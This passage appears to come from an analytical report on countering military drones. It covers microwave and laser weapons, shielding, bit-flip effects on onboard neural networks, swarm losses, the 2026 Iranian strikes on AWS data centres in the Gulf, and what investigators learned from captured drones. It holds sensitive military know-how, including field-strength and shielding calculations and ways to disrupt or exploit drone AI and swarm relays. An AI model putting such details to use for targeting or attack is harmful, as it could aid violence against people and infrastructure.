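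Hawaii's experience is an especially poor guide to drones. A drone's short wires would pick up less current than long streetlight circuits do, but modern chips are far more delicate than the equipment of 1962, much of which used vacuum tubes and heavy metal cases. Savage and colleagues point out that nobody has experience of what a real E1 pulse does to modern systems.

### Microwave weapons on trial

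A microwave weapon produces an effect similar to that of E1, but over a small area. Its antenna, which a crew can point at a drone or a swarm, sends out pulses that typically last less than a millionth of a second.

Jamming does little to a drone that has already locked onto its target, and nothing to one controlled through a glass fibre. A microwave weapon can stop both because it attacks their circuits. Glass doesn't conduct electricity, so the fibre picks up nothing, but the drone still has a battery, a processor and wires to its motors. The weapon's effects also tend to outlast the pulse, whereas a jammed receiver works again once the jamming stops.

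The British Army tested a radio-wave weapon against drones at a test range in Wales in April 2025. *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (Ruitenberg, 2025) reports that soldiers brought down two swarms in one engagement and more than 100 drones over all the trials. The government put the weapon's range at up to 1 kilometre and its cost at 10 pence a shot, after more than £40 million of research and development. *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, by the defence ministry's equipment agency, DE&S, quotes the sergeant who first brought down a drone with the weapon. He found it easy to use but wanted "improvements on range and power". Neither account gives the number of drones that survived, so we can't calculate a success rate.

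The American company Epirus delivered a first prototype based on its Leonidas microwave weapon to the US Army in 2023, after what the company called a successful acceptance test (Judson, 2023, *Army gets first high-power microwave prototype to counter drone swarms*). Epirus (2025) reported that Leonidas disabled 61 of 61 drones at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on 26 August 2025, including 49 with a single pulse. *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (Axios, 2025), by a reporter who was there, confirms that the 49 quadcopters came down together.

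The 61 drones count as far fewer than 61 independent tests, because 49 of them were in one swarm, were of only two types, and were hit by the same pulse. If that pulse was strong enough to bring down one drone of a type, it was probably strong enough for the others nearby. Epirus also says it arranged the event for spectators and within the site's range restrictions, and it doesn't give the distances. Scoles reports in *The Pentagon tests lasers and microwaves against drone swarms* that a US Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down all 12 drones in a swarm at White Sands in June 2026.

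The Ejderha, a newer weapon from the Turkish company Aselsan, is aimed specifically at drones that resist jamming. Morales (2026) reports on it in *Defense firm’s EMP ‘Dragon’ weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously*. The figure of 51 comes from Aselsan.

In October 2026 the Pentagon named four directed-energy weapons for a year-long trial at American bases. Only Leonidas uses microwaves. The other three are lasers: AeroVironment's Palletized High-Energy Laser, Kord's Firefly and Boeing's Compact Laser Weapon System. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*, reports that service members will operate and maintain the weapons, so the trial should give better evidence than a manufacturer's demonstration. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs the trial, told DefenseScoop that the military had proved "the science works" but still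 had to learn how to use the weapons in operations.

### Range, power and friendly losses

The electric field from a microwave weapon weakens in proportion to distance. In open air it is roughly:

field (volts per metre) = √(30 × effective radiated power in watts) ÷ distance in metres

Effective radiated power accounts for how much the antenna focuses the transmitter's power. A 100-kilowatt transmitter whose antenna concentrates its power by a factor of 10,000 has an effective radiated power of a billion watts. Stoudt puts the effective radiated power of most weapons in development between a million and a trillion watts.

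| Effective radiated power | Field at 100 metres | Field at 1 kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million watts | 55 volts per metre | 5.5 volts per metre |
| 1 billion watts | 1,700 volts per metre | 170 volts per metre |
| 1 trillion watts | 55,000 volts per metre | 5,500 volts per metre |

At 1 kilometre, even the strongest weapon in the table produces a field only about a ninth as strong as a 50,000-volt nuclear pulse. Doubling the range takes four times the effective power. Epirus expects its 2025 version to have more than twice the range of the 2022 model in a housing of the same size, which means at least four times the effective power if the drones are equally tough.

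A designer can get some of that increase by focusing the beam more tightly, but a tighter beam covers fewer drones. At 1 kilometre, the beam from an antenna that concentrates power 10,000 times is about 40 metres wide. A swarm spread over several hundred metres would force the weapon to fire in many directions, which would reduce its main advantage over a laser.

Range also determines how much time the crew has. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 1 kilometre in 36 seconds. If it loses power at a height of 100 metres, it can travel about another 125 metres before hitting the ground. A drone already diving at its target may still hit it.

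These weapons therefore suit bases and vehicles better than cities. Kyiv covers about 840 square kilometres, and a weapon with a range of 1 kilometre covers about 3, so the city would need about 270 of them even if the areas they covered didn't overlap. The US Marine Corps has ordered a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon for close defence, according to Aviation Week's *USMC Orders New Epirus High-Power Microwave Counter-UAS System*. Lockheed Martin is trying to overcome the short range by mounting the weapon on a reusable drone. The company says this interceptor can disable more than 50 drones in one mission, but it plans more testing, according to UAS Magazine's *Lockheed Martin unveils reusable high-power microwave drone interceptor at Farnborough*.

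The low price per shot leaves out the price of the weapon. Unmanned Airspace reports a US Army contract worth $43.6 million that includes two second-generation systems based on Leonidas. The contract covers other things too, so each system costs at most about $22 million, and probably less. That maximum would buy about 8,700 of Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptors. A microwave weapon at that price makes sense where large swarms arrive often, or where a base cannot risk running out of interceptors. Ross also told reporters that he was sceptical of arguments based only on cost per shot.

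The beam also affects friendly electronics, so a wide beam can bring down interceptor drones along with the attackers they are chasing. Epirus says Leonidas can avoid this. In its demonstration, an audience member picked one of two drones flying close together, and the weapon brought down only that one. This would be harder among dozens of fast-moving drones. At American bases, the military also has to coordinate the trial with the civil aviation authorities.

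### Is AI especially vulnerable?

Onboard AI makes a drone less vulnerable to pulses that enter through its antennas, because the drone can finish its attack without a radio link and may not need satellite navigation either. But it also adds a processor, memory and a camera that the drone cannot do without, all of which are vulnerable to pulses that enter through wiring and gaps in the casing.

A restart also does more harm to a drone that relies on AI. Suppose a fixed-wing drone has locked onto a truck and lost its link to the pilot, and then a microwave pulse restarts its onboard computer. The drone may still be flying when the software comes back, but the record of which truck the pilot chose is gone unless the designers made the drone save it. The pilot cannot mark the truck again without a link, so the drone must abandon the attack or, if it has the software to do so, choose a target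 itself.

Radio waves can also interfere with what the camera sends to the computer. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2022), in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, tested this on CCD sensors, which are found in professional, scientific and some military cameras. The sensor outputs the brightness of each pixel as a small voltage, and the researchers used radio waves to add to that voltage. They could change the image down to single pixels, and they disrupted barcode-reading software.

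In principle, this would let an attacker insert an adversarial example without painting a truck, but the attacker would have to match the timing of a camera on a moving drone to within a tiny fraction of a second, from hundreds of metres away. Most small drones also use a different type of sensor, which turns the voltages into numbers on the chip and leaves less wiring to interfere with.

A camera that reads 1,080 rows 30 times a second spends about 31 millionths of a second on each row, so a microwave pulse lasting less than a millionth of a second spoils at most a small part of one row. Tracking software would be largely unaffected. To ruin the picture, a microwave weapon must fire thousands of pulses a second or disrupt the camera's electronics altogether.

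Errors in memory could last longer. The computer stores a model's weights as bits (ones and zeros), and a surge can flip some of them. The model then uses the wrong weights on every frame until the computer reloads the correct ones. The effect depends on which bits flip. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by 0.00000006, while flipping the most important bit of its exponent turns it into 170 trillion trillion trillion.

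Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, searched the 93 million bits of an image-recognition model's weights for those an attacker could flip to do the most damage. Flipping 13 of them cut the model's accuracy from 69.8 percent to 0.1 percent, while flipping 100 bits at random cut it by less than 1 percentage point.

The result for random bit flips is the better guide to microwave weapons, because nobody can aim a pulse at 13 particular bits from a distance. The model in that experiment stored each weight in 8 bits, a format many small AI chips use, so one flip could change a weight by at most about half its range. A model with 32-bit floating-point weights would be more vulnerable, because about 3 in every 100 random flips would hit the most important exponent bit, and one such flip could ruin the model's output.

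The same surge would also reach the processor and the memory that holds the program, where one wrong bit can halt the computer. A pulse strong enough to corrupt many weights will therefore probably crash the computer first. No one seems to have published a test of a microwave weapon against a neural network in flight, so this is a judgement based on separate experiments.

In rarer cases, the drone keeps flying with a damaged model. This is more worrying in an autonomous weapon, because it may attack the wrong thing. Electronics can act on commands that nobody gave. Savage and colleagues mention a case in which radar pulses triggered the firing circuit of a missile on a fighter aircraft that was on a carrier's deck.

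Designers can guard against this cheaply. The software can regularly check the weights against a stored checksum, a short number calculated from the correct file, and reload the weights if the check fails. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits automatically, and a watchdog circuit can restart a frozen processor.

### Shielding, and why cheap drones lack it

A closed metal box keeps radio energy out. Engineers measure the protection in decibels. Power depends on the square of the field, so a tenfold drop in field strength is 20 decibels, not 10:

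field inside = field outside ÷ 10^(decibels ÷ 20)

With 80 decibels of protection, the field inside is 10,000 times weaker, so 50,000 volts per metre becomes 5. A 10-centimetre wire then picks up half a volt instead of 5,000 volts.

MIL-STD-188-125, the US military standard for ground facilities with urgent, critical communications, requires at least 80 decibels of shielding. CISA's guidelines recommend 80 decibels where an outage of more than a few seconds would be unacceptable, and at least 30 where an outage of a few minutes would be tolerable. MIL-STD-464C sets electromagnetic requirements for whole systems, including aircraft and weapons.

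Even 30 decibels of shielding would greatly reduce a microwave weapon's range. It weakens the field by a factor of about 32, so a weapon that could disable an unshielded drone at 1 kilometre could disable a shielded one only within about 32 metres. With 10 decibels, the distance would be about 320 metres.

Metal shielding needn't be heavy. Aluminium a tenth of a millimetre thick, around a box measuring 10 by 10 by 5 centimetres, weighs about 11 grams. The difficulty is in the openings, because gaps and pinholes let in radio energy, particularly at higher frequencies, according to WBDG, an American guide to building design. Microwaves have short wavelengths, so they can pass through gaps too small to let in most of a nuclear pulse. At 3 gigahertz, they pass easily through a slot 5 centimetres long.

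A small drone has many such openings. Air has to cool the processor, light has to reach the camera, and wires have to run from the box to the motors and battery. Each wire needs a filter where it enters the box, or it will carry the surge inside. Every antenna has to let its own signal through, so that path can't be fully blocked.

CISA estimated in 2019 that even the strongest protection would add only 1 to 5 percent to the cost of a new system if designers planned it from the start. Stoudt adds that protecting a system already in use is much more expensive and often fails. CISA's figure is for infrastructure and its equipment, and probably doesn't carry over to drones. The cost of filters, special doors and regular testing is easier to fit into the budget for a communications bunker than into the price of a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

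Even if shielding adds only 5 percent to a drone's price, it might not be worth buying yet. An army with a fixed budget would get about 5 percent fewer drones, so the shielding would pay for itself only if microwave weapons would otherwise bring down about one drone in twenty. In Ukraine, jammers, guns and interceptors are much more common threats. If microwave weapons become common enough, drone makers will have a reason to add shielding, and the weapons will then have to get much closer to their targets.

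## What does physical damage do to drones, swarms and data centres?

Physical damage can stop any drone, including one that needs no radio link, doesn't use satellite navigation and is shielded against microwaves. How much damage it takes depends on which part breaks and whether the software can compensate. A swarm can lose most of its drones and still do harm. The data centres behind military AI are more vulnerable because they are few, large and easy to find.

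### One damaged drone

A camera is easy to blind with a laser because its lens concentrates light. If a lens 5 millimetres wide focuses the beam to a spot 5 thousandths of a millimetre wide, the light on the sensor is a million times more intense than at the lens. A weak beam fills part of the picture with glare until the beam moves away, while a strong one damages the sensor permanently. The laser has to be in the camera's view, so a good place for it is next to the target the drone is diving at. Designers can fit a filter to block the beam, but only if they know which wavelength to expect.

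A knock that shifts the camera is harder to notice, because the picture still looks normal. On an attack drone it may not matter. If the camera points 2 degrees to one side and the software steers to keep a truck in the middle of the picture, the drone flies a slight curve but still reaches the truck. If a reconnaissance drone with the same fault reports the position of a truck 3 kilometres away, the coordinates will be about 105 metres off, and artillery that uses them will probably miss.

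Losing a rotor is more serious. A quadcopter uses four motors to control its lift and its rotation around three axes, so with three motors it can't control all four. In *Stability and Control of a Quadrocopter Despite the Complete Loss of One, Two, or Three Propellers* (2014), Mark Mueller and Raffaello D'Andrea describe software that lets the drone spin continuously around one axis and moves it sideways by tilting that axis. In experiments, this worked after the loss of one propeller or two opposite ones. It could bring a reconnaissance drone home, but an attack drone that steers by camera would struggle because the spin blurs the image. At three turns a second, a sideways-facing camera with a 60-degree view and 1,920 pixels across smears each point over about 350 pixels during an exposure of a hundredth of a second.

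The software has to detect a fault before it can respond. A common method is to predict each sensor reading from the drone's recent movement and calculate the difference:

residual = measured value − predicted value

If the residual stays above a limit for several readings in a row, the software stops using that sensor. With a lower limit, the software detects damage sooner but also rejects good sensors in turbulence. Backup sensors help identify the faulty one. If two altimeters read 100 and 140 metres, one must be wrong, but the software can't tell which. If a third reads 101 metres, the software can reject the 140-metre reading.

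Backups add weight and cost, so they make more sense on a reusable aircraft than on a small attack drone that flies once. A drone that loses its camera 20 metres from a truck will probably hit the truck anyway.

### Guns, nets, interceptors and lasers

Drones are hard to hit with guns mainly because they move while the bullet is in flight. A bullet that averages 700 metres per second takes 1.4 seconds to travel a kilometre, and in that time a drone at 180 kilometres an hour moves about 70 metres. The gunner therefore has to aim at where the drone will be. Some anti-aircraft guns make this easier by firing shells that burst near the target and scatter fragments.

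Nets need no aiming. Both armies in Ukraine hang them over roads and positions, where they catch a drone's propellers or set off its warhead before it reaches a vehicle. They work equally well against drones guided by radio, fibre or AI. But an explosion can leave a hole that the next drone can fly through, and nobody can hang nets over a whole city.

Interceptor drones have made air defence much cheaper. The cost per kill is the price of a shot divided by its chance of hitting. If half of Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptors hit, each kill costs $5,000, compared with about $556,000 for a $500,000 missile that hits 90 percent of the time. Stings would still be cheaper per kill if 99 in 100 missed. These figures exclude the cost of radars and crews. Interceptors also have to reach the attacker in time, which is harder against Russia's newer jet-powered drones.

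A laser weapon heats one spot on a drone until something melts, burns or breaks. The British government puts the cost of a shot from its DragonFire laser at about £10. However, the beam may have to stay on the drone for several seconds, and fog, rain and smoke weaken it. A laser with a range of 2 kilometres that needs 5 seconds per drone could stop at most 14 drones from a group approaching together at 100 kilometres an hour. The Pentagon's year-long trial should provide better evidence on lasers.

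Reliable kill rates for a single type of weapon are scarce. Counts for whole nights are more informative, although they come from the defending side. The Ukrainian Air Force's counts imply that Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the drones on one night in September 2024 and 40 percent on one night that November. Electronic warfare may have diverted many of the drones that were not shot down on the November night, so that night was not necessarily worse for Ukraine.

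### Fifty drones at once

Suppose 50 drones attack, and the defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, 50 × 0.1 = 5 get through. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

| Chance of stopping each drone | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
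| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

Raising the share of drones stopped from 90 to 95 percent halves the number that get through. The table's figures hold only if the defence is as effective against the fiftieth drone as against the first, but a real defence can run out of time or ammunition. If it can engage only 30 of the 50 drones and stops 90 percent of those, it stops 27 and lets 23 through. Attackers therefore have good reason to send drones all at once and mix in decoys.

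What the surviving drones can do depends on how the swarm makes decisions. Under central control, one drone or ground station assigns all the targets. If the controller is one of the 50 drones, and the defence stops it before it has assigned any targets, the attack fails. At the same 90 percent rate, that happens in nine attacks out of ten. In the other one, about six drones arrive with working instructions. That is an average of 0.6 useful drones per attack, compared with 5 if every drone can carry on alone.

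Designers can reduce the risk from losing a swarm's leader with a list of successors. The leader sends out a regular signal, and if it stops, the next drone on the list takes over. But jamming can trigger the same handover while the leader is still flying, and the swarm may then split into groups that attack the same target.

Under distributed control, each drone follows the same rules and exchanges information with its neighbours, so the swarm's performance falls gradually as it loses drones. If 50 drones share a search of 100 square kilometres, each covers 2 square kilometres. After ten losses, the other 40 must cover 2.5 each, which takes 25 percent longer. After 45 losses, the search takes ten times as long, and the remaining drones' batteries will probably run out before they finish.

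A distributed swarm can still have weak points if a few drones relay most of the messages. Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási simulated this kind of network in *Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks* (2000). When they removed 5 percent of the nodes at random, communication among the rest was unaffected. When they removed the 5 percent with the most connections, the average number of steps between nodes doubled. Their networks were far larger than any drone swarm, so these figures won't apply to one. But an enemy who can find the busiest relays by their radio signals should probably shoot those first.

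### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran's 2026 attacks on Amazon are the best evidence of what bombing does to the data centres that run AI. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider, rents out computing from 39 geographic regions. Each region has at least three "availability zones", which are separate clusters of data centres within 100 kilometres of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). If one data centre fails, others are supposed to take over its work.

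The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. The same morning, a drone strike nearby damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, it is unclear whether that drone was aimed at the data centre or at something else.

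AWS at first reported only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS took nearly 36 hours to confirm that the objects were drones, The Stack reports. Fire crews shut off the power at one site, including the generators, according to Morocco World News, so servers that the drones had missed stopped too. Water from the firefighting did further damage.

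About 60 AWS services failed, including EC2 (processing power), S3 (storage) and DynamoDB (databases), according to Windows Report's *Amazon Warns of Unpredictable Cloud Operations After Middle East Data Center Damage*. Other companies build their products on these services, so the failure spread to banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

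The strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says this made standard recovery plans fail, because they rely on the zones to back each other up. Suppose each zone normally uses 60 percent of its capacity. If one fails, the other two can absorb its work by running at 90 percent, but if two fail, the third would have to run at 180 percent.

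AWS expected full restoration to take at least a day, but eleven days later the UAE data centres were still not working normally. In early April Iran struck in Bahrain again, a day after its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) threatened American technology companies, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. A second Bahrain zone failed that month, which took the whole region offline. On 30 April Amazon said repairs in both countries would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*.

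On 21 July the IRGC claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Satellite images reviewed by Bloomberg showed damage at two sites but not its extent (OODA Loop, *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*). BTW Media points out that the Bahrain region was already down, so customers may have noticed nothing.

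On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in a particular one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. By the time of the announcement, most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

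### Why Iran struck, and the effect on US forces

Iran's explanation changed. In March the Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify how the data centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security finds it unclear how bombing them would reveal this support. State media also argued that the US military uses AI systems on AWS, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to Tech Policy Press. The IRGC then described its April strike as retaliation for "assassinations" of Iranians, China Daily (2026) reports. It described the July strike as a response to an American attack on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin.

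RUSI thinks Iran very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose, but very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used them. It suggests that Iran may have wanted to scare off investors, disrupt daily life and perhaps damage some military capability. The first two motives fit the evidence better. The Intercept (2026) reports that on 11 March the Tasnim news agency listed dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others as suitable targets. A list that long suggests a campaign against American technology companies in general.

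There is no public evidence that the strikes hindered US forces. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that AWS avoided a question about whether the three sites did military work, and that the Pentagon did not immediately respond. The US military does depend on AWS, which hosts Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled command software. Several news organisations have also reported that American forces used Claude during the attacks on Iran. But the Pentagon requires cloud companies to store its data in the United States or on Pentagon premises unless an official approves an exception. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive work in the United States, though the Gulf sites could have held contractors' data.

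The direct effect on American operations was therefore probably small, but the Gulf governments had more to lose. DefenseScoop, citing material that AWS published before the war, reports that Bahrain had moved about 85 percent of its government data to the AWS region there. Neither Markovic nor Haranas reports whether any of that data was among the permanent losses.

### Protecting the buildings, or doing without them

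Data centres have fences, guards and cameras to keep out intruders, but these don't stop missiles. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes data centres as hard to hide and extremely costly to secure against physical attack. Some of the most vulnerable equipment is outside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, says that knocking out some of the cooling units can take a data centre fully offline. Without cooling, 10 megawatts of servers in a hall with 50,000 cubic metres of air would heat that air by about 1°C every 6 seconds. Walls and metal racks absorb some of the heat, but the operator may have only minutes to shut the servers down.

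The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Rock and concrete would protect the servers, but their heat still has to reach the surface, so some cooling equipment would remain exposed. Spare cooling units some distance apart would help, as would fire walls that let crews cut power to one hall without shutting down the rest.

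Air defence can reduce the number of hits, but it won't stop them all. The UAE said early in the war that it had faced 541 drones and 165 ballistic missiles and had intercepted most of them, according to ABC News (2026). If it stopped 90 percent of the drones, about 54 got through. Defending each site separately could stop more of them, and the interceptors would be affordable. Amazon plans to spend $6 billion on a new campus in Louisiana, Haranas reports, and 1 percent of that would buy 24,000 Sting interceptor drones. Keeping radars and crews ready day and night for years would be harder. Such small drones would also be of little use against the cruise missiles that Iran says it fired in July.

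Spreading work across distant sites has the best record so far, since most AWS customers recovered that way. The copies have to be far apart. Iran damaged AWS's UAE and Bahrain regions on the same morning. But distance slows computing. A signal in glass fibre takes about a thousandth of a second to travel 100 kilometres and back, which is short enough for a database to wait for a second copy to confirm every change. At 5,000 kilometres the wait is at least 50 times longer, so many users let the distant copy lag slightly behind. They then lose the most recent data if the main site is destroyed.

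The copies must also be made before the attack, because sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days, even if the cables survive. Gorman warns that the region has few fibre routes and that a deliberate attack on them could make it hard to move work elsewhere. According to Kahn, seventeen undersea cables pass through the Red Sea.

Spreading military computing across many data centres makes it harder for an enemy to find the one running a particular task. RUSI notes that cloud companies don't publish where they run each customer's work and can move it between sites. But this also puts civilian users of the same buildings at risk, and UNIDIR warns that an attacker might strike data centres in neutral countries.

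Armies can avoid some of this dependence by running models close to where they use them. Just Security says militaries often do this because sending data to a distant server takes too long in a fast-moving operation. Smaller models are easier to run this way. An image-recognition model with 25 million weights, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 25 megabytes and fits easily on a drone. A language model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at the same precision and needs a rack of specialised chips. A command post could run a 7-billion-weight language model on a laptop, but its analysis would usually be worse than the larger model's.

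Even small models need larger computers for retraining than for running, so if the developers lose their servers, the next paint scheme the enemy uses to fool a model will keep working for longer.

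## What does an enemy gain by capturing a system?

An enemy can learn from a captured drone how to build one, where its owner planned to send it and what its software recognises as a target. Much of this goes out of date within weeks, but the aircraft's design can stay useful for years. So can the weaknesses of its AI model, because the next version often shares them.

### What is on board

How long each item stays useful depends mostly on how quickly the owner can change it. The times below are rough estimates.

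| What the captor finds | What the captor can do with it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Move, hide or defend the targets | Hours to days |
| Radio keys | Read or forge messages | Until the owner changes them |
| Recorded video and positions | Find launch sites and crews | Days for troops, years for terrain |
| Stored maps | Work out routes and areas of interest | Weeks |
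| Model weights | Prepare camouflage and decoys | Weeks to months |
| Electronic parts | Trace suppliers, look for faults | Months to years |
| Airframe | Copy it | Years |

An enemy that captures a radio key may also be able to read all the encrypted messages it has recorded over the previous months, unless the radios create a new key for each session.

The maps stored on a captured drone can reveal where its owner wants to fly, even when the images are public, because the owner chose which area to load. A 100-gigabyte drive like the one in Russia's V2U could hold uncompressed colour images of about 33,000 square kilometres at one metre per pixel, an area larger than Belgium.

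### The stealth drone in Iran

In early December 2011 the CIA lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone, and Iranian television showed it looking almost undamaged. The RQ-170 predates modern machine learning, but its capture has an unusually long public record.

Iran said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the RQ-170 drone about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border and landed it. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the control links, which left the drone on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions that made it land in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American engineers objected that the drone navigates mainly by inertial sensors. The US government said its operators had lost control, and one official saw no sign of hostile fire, which does not rule out electronic interference.

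The wreck did not settle whether the drone had been hijacked. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, thought an intact airframe ruled out engine or navigation failure and left either an electronic attack or a glitch in the command system. Some US officials said the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had reassembled and painted it for the cameras. If they were right, the drone crashed, which could have happened without a hijacking. Landing a jet gently at a chosen place would also take far finer control than the Texas team achieved over a hovering helicopter in 2012. A malfunction therefore seems more likely than the engineer's account, although the public evidence rules out neither.

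In April 2012 Iran said it was building a replica of the captured RQ-170. In May 2014 it displayed one, which people familiar with the RQ-170 called a static mock-up. It claimed a first flight that November, nearly three years after the capture, and in 2016 it unveiled two drones of similar shape, the full-size Simorgh and the smaller Saeqeh. Israel shot down a Saeqeh in February 2018. Tomer Bar, an Israeli air force general, said it was quite advanced and emulated Western technology. Iran got a working aircraft from the capture, but it took years, and a similar outline does not prove that Iran also copied the engine, sensors or radar-absorbing materials.

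US officials doubted that Iran would recover much data, because the drone had safeguards in case of capture. In February 2013 Iran released video that it said came from the drone, apparently showing a landing at Kandahar in Afghanistan. If the video is genuine, the safeguards did not protect all of the drone's recordings.

### Copying in the other direction

American engineers have since reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed-136 drone to build the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, according to *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026). US forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran.

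A Shahed is much easier to copy than an RQ-170 because it is a simple aircraft made to be cheap. Its makers also cannot keep its shape secret, because every attack scatters wreckage over the enemy's territory. LUCAS now has the same problem, even outside war. Altman and Rogoway (2026), in *Shahed-136 Clone Found By Florida Fisherman*, report that a drone apparently of the same family was found in the sea off Florida in September, after Eglin Air Force Base lost it.

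In November the IRGC said it had seized two LUCAS drones, according to Press TV's *Three violating vessels explode in Hormuz, two LUCAS drones captured* (2026). Press TV is Iranian state media, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is true, Iran will learn little from the airframe, which is derived from an Iranian design, but the radio, navigation equipment and software would be worth more.

An enemy that captures a drone can gain useful data from it even if the hardware is old. Iran said on 8 September that it had captured a US underwater drone at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz, as Ali and Brock (2026) report in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*. The United States confirmed losing an "older model", according to Singsit (2026), in *US admits underwater drone loss as Iran claims seizure*. That suggests the hardware held few secrets, though American officials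 would probably play down the loss in any case. Press TV's *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026) lists navigation data and intelligence about the seabed among Iran's possible gains. A seabed survey can stay accurate for years, and it also shows where the US Navy thought it worth surveying.

### What investigators found in the V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, published its findings on the V2U attack drone in June 2025. The drone's computer was a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module for running AI models, on a circuit board from the Chinese company Leetop. The module compared camera images with stored terrain data so the drone could navigate despite jamming. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that investigators have since found the same type of module in a Shahed variant, a cruise missile called the S-71M Monochrome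 and the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia builds in large numbers.

Captured parts help Ukraine trace Russia's suppliers. The missile's Nvidia module dates from March 2025, and HUR added it to its public database in August 2026, so it took at most 17 months to go from the factory to a Russian missile to Ukrainian hands. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, but that it is available through resale markets.

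An enemy can learn little from hardware alone about how much the software does without human control. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, bases her assessment of the V2U drone on its behaviour in battle, which includes selecting targets independently and coordinating in groups using visual markings. But DroneXL, citing The New York Times, reports that on some V2U flights a human picked the objective and the software handled only the last stretch of the flight. Two identical wrecks could therefore come from flights with very different degrees of human control.

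### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack, which drew on evidence from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

The Molniya drone that struck the city flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The Molniyas that investigators examined had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. Officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read code showing what kinds of targets it had been trained to recognise, including propane tanks.

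The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the drone towards a specific petrol station. DroneXL reports that, according to investigators, the drone's software chose the exact object to hit once it got close, most likely the propane tanks. The drone then failed to get round a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

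There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone. A drone without an antenna cannot receive a pilot's commands by radio, and three days before the strike Serhii Beskrestnov had reported a Molniya with only a camera and a computer. It is also fairly clear that people chose the petrol station. Russian drones hit petrol stations in the city 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, which looks like a deliberate campaign.

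There is less evidence about what the software decided. The code shows only what the hardware could do, though DroneXL calls it "proof of what the hardware was doing". DroneXL also argues that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for a Jetson, but comparing camera images with a stored map needs a capable processor. The target code is better evidence, and makes it likely that the drone was meant to find a tank by itself. But Meduza's list of evidence includes no log of what the software detected on that flight, so the claim that it had already chosen a tank seems to be inferred from the code.

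The computer the experts read may not have come from the drone that killed the three people. Several Molniyas failed to explode and stayed largely intact, and the Times photographed the modules from two of them. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Officials say that drone's computer was readable too. Even if they are mistaken, drones from the same series of attacks probably carried similar software.

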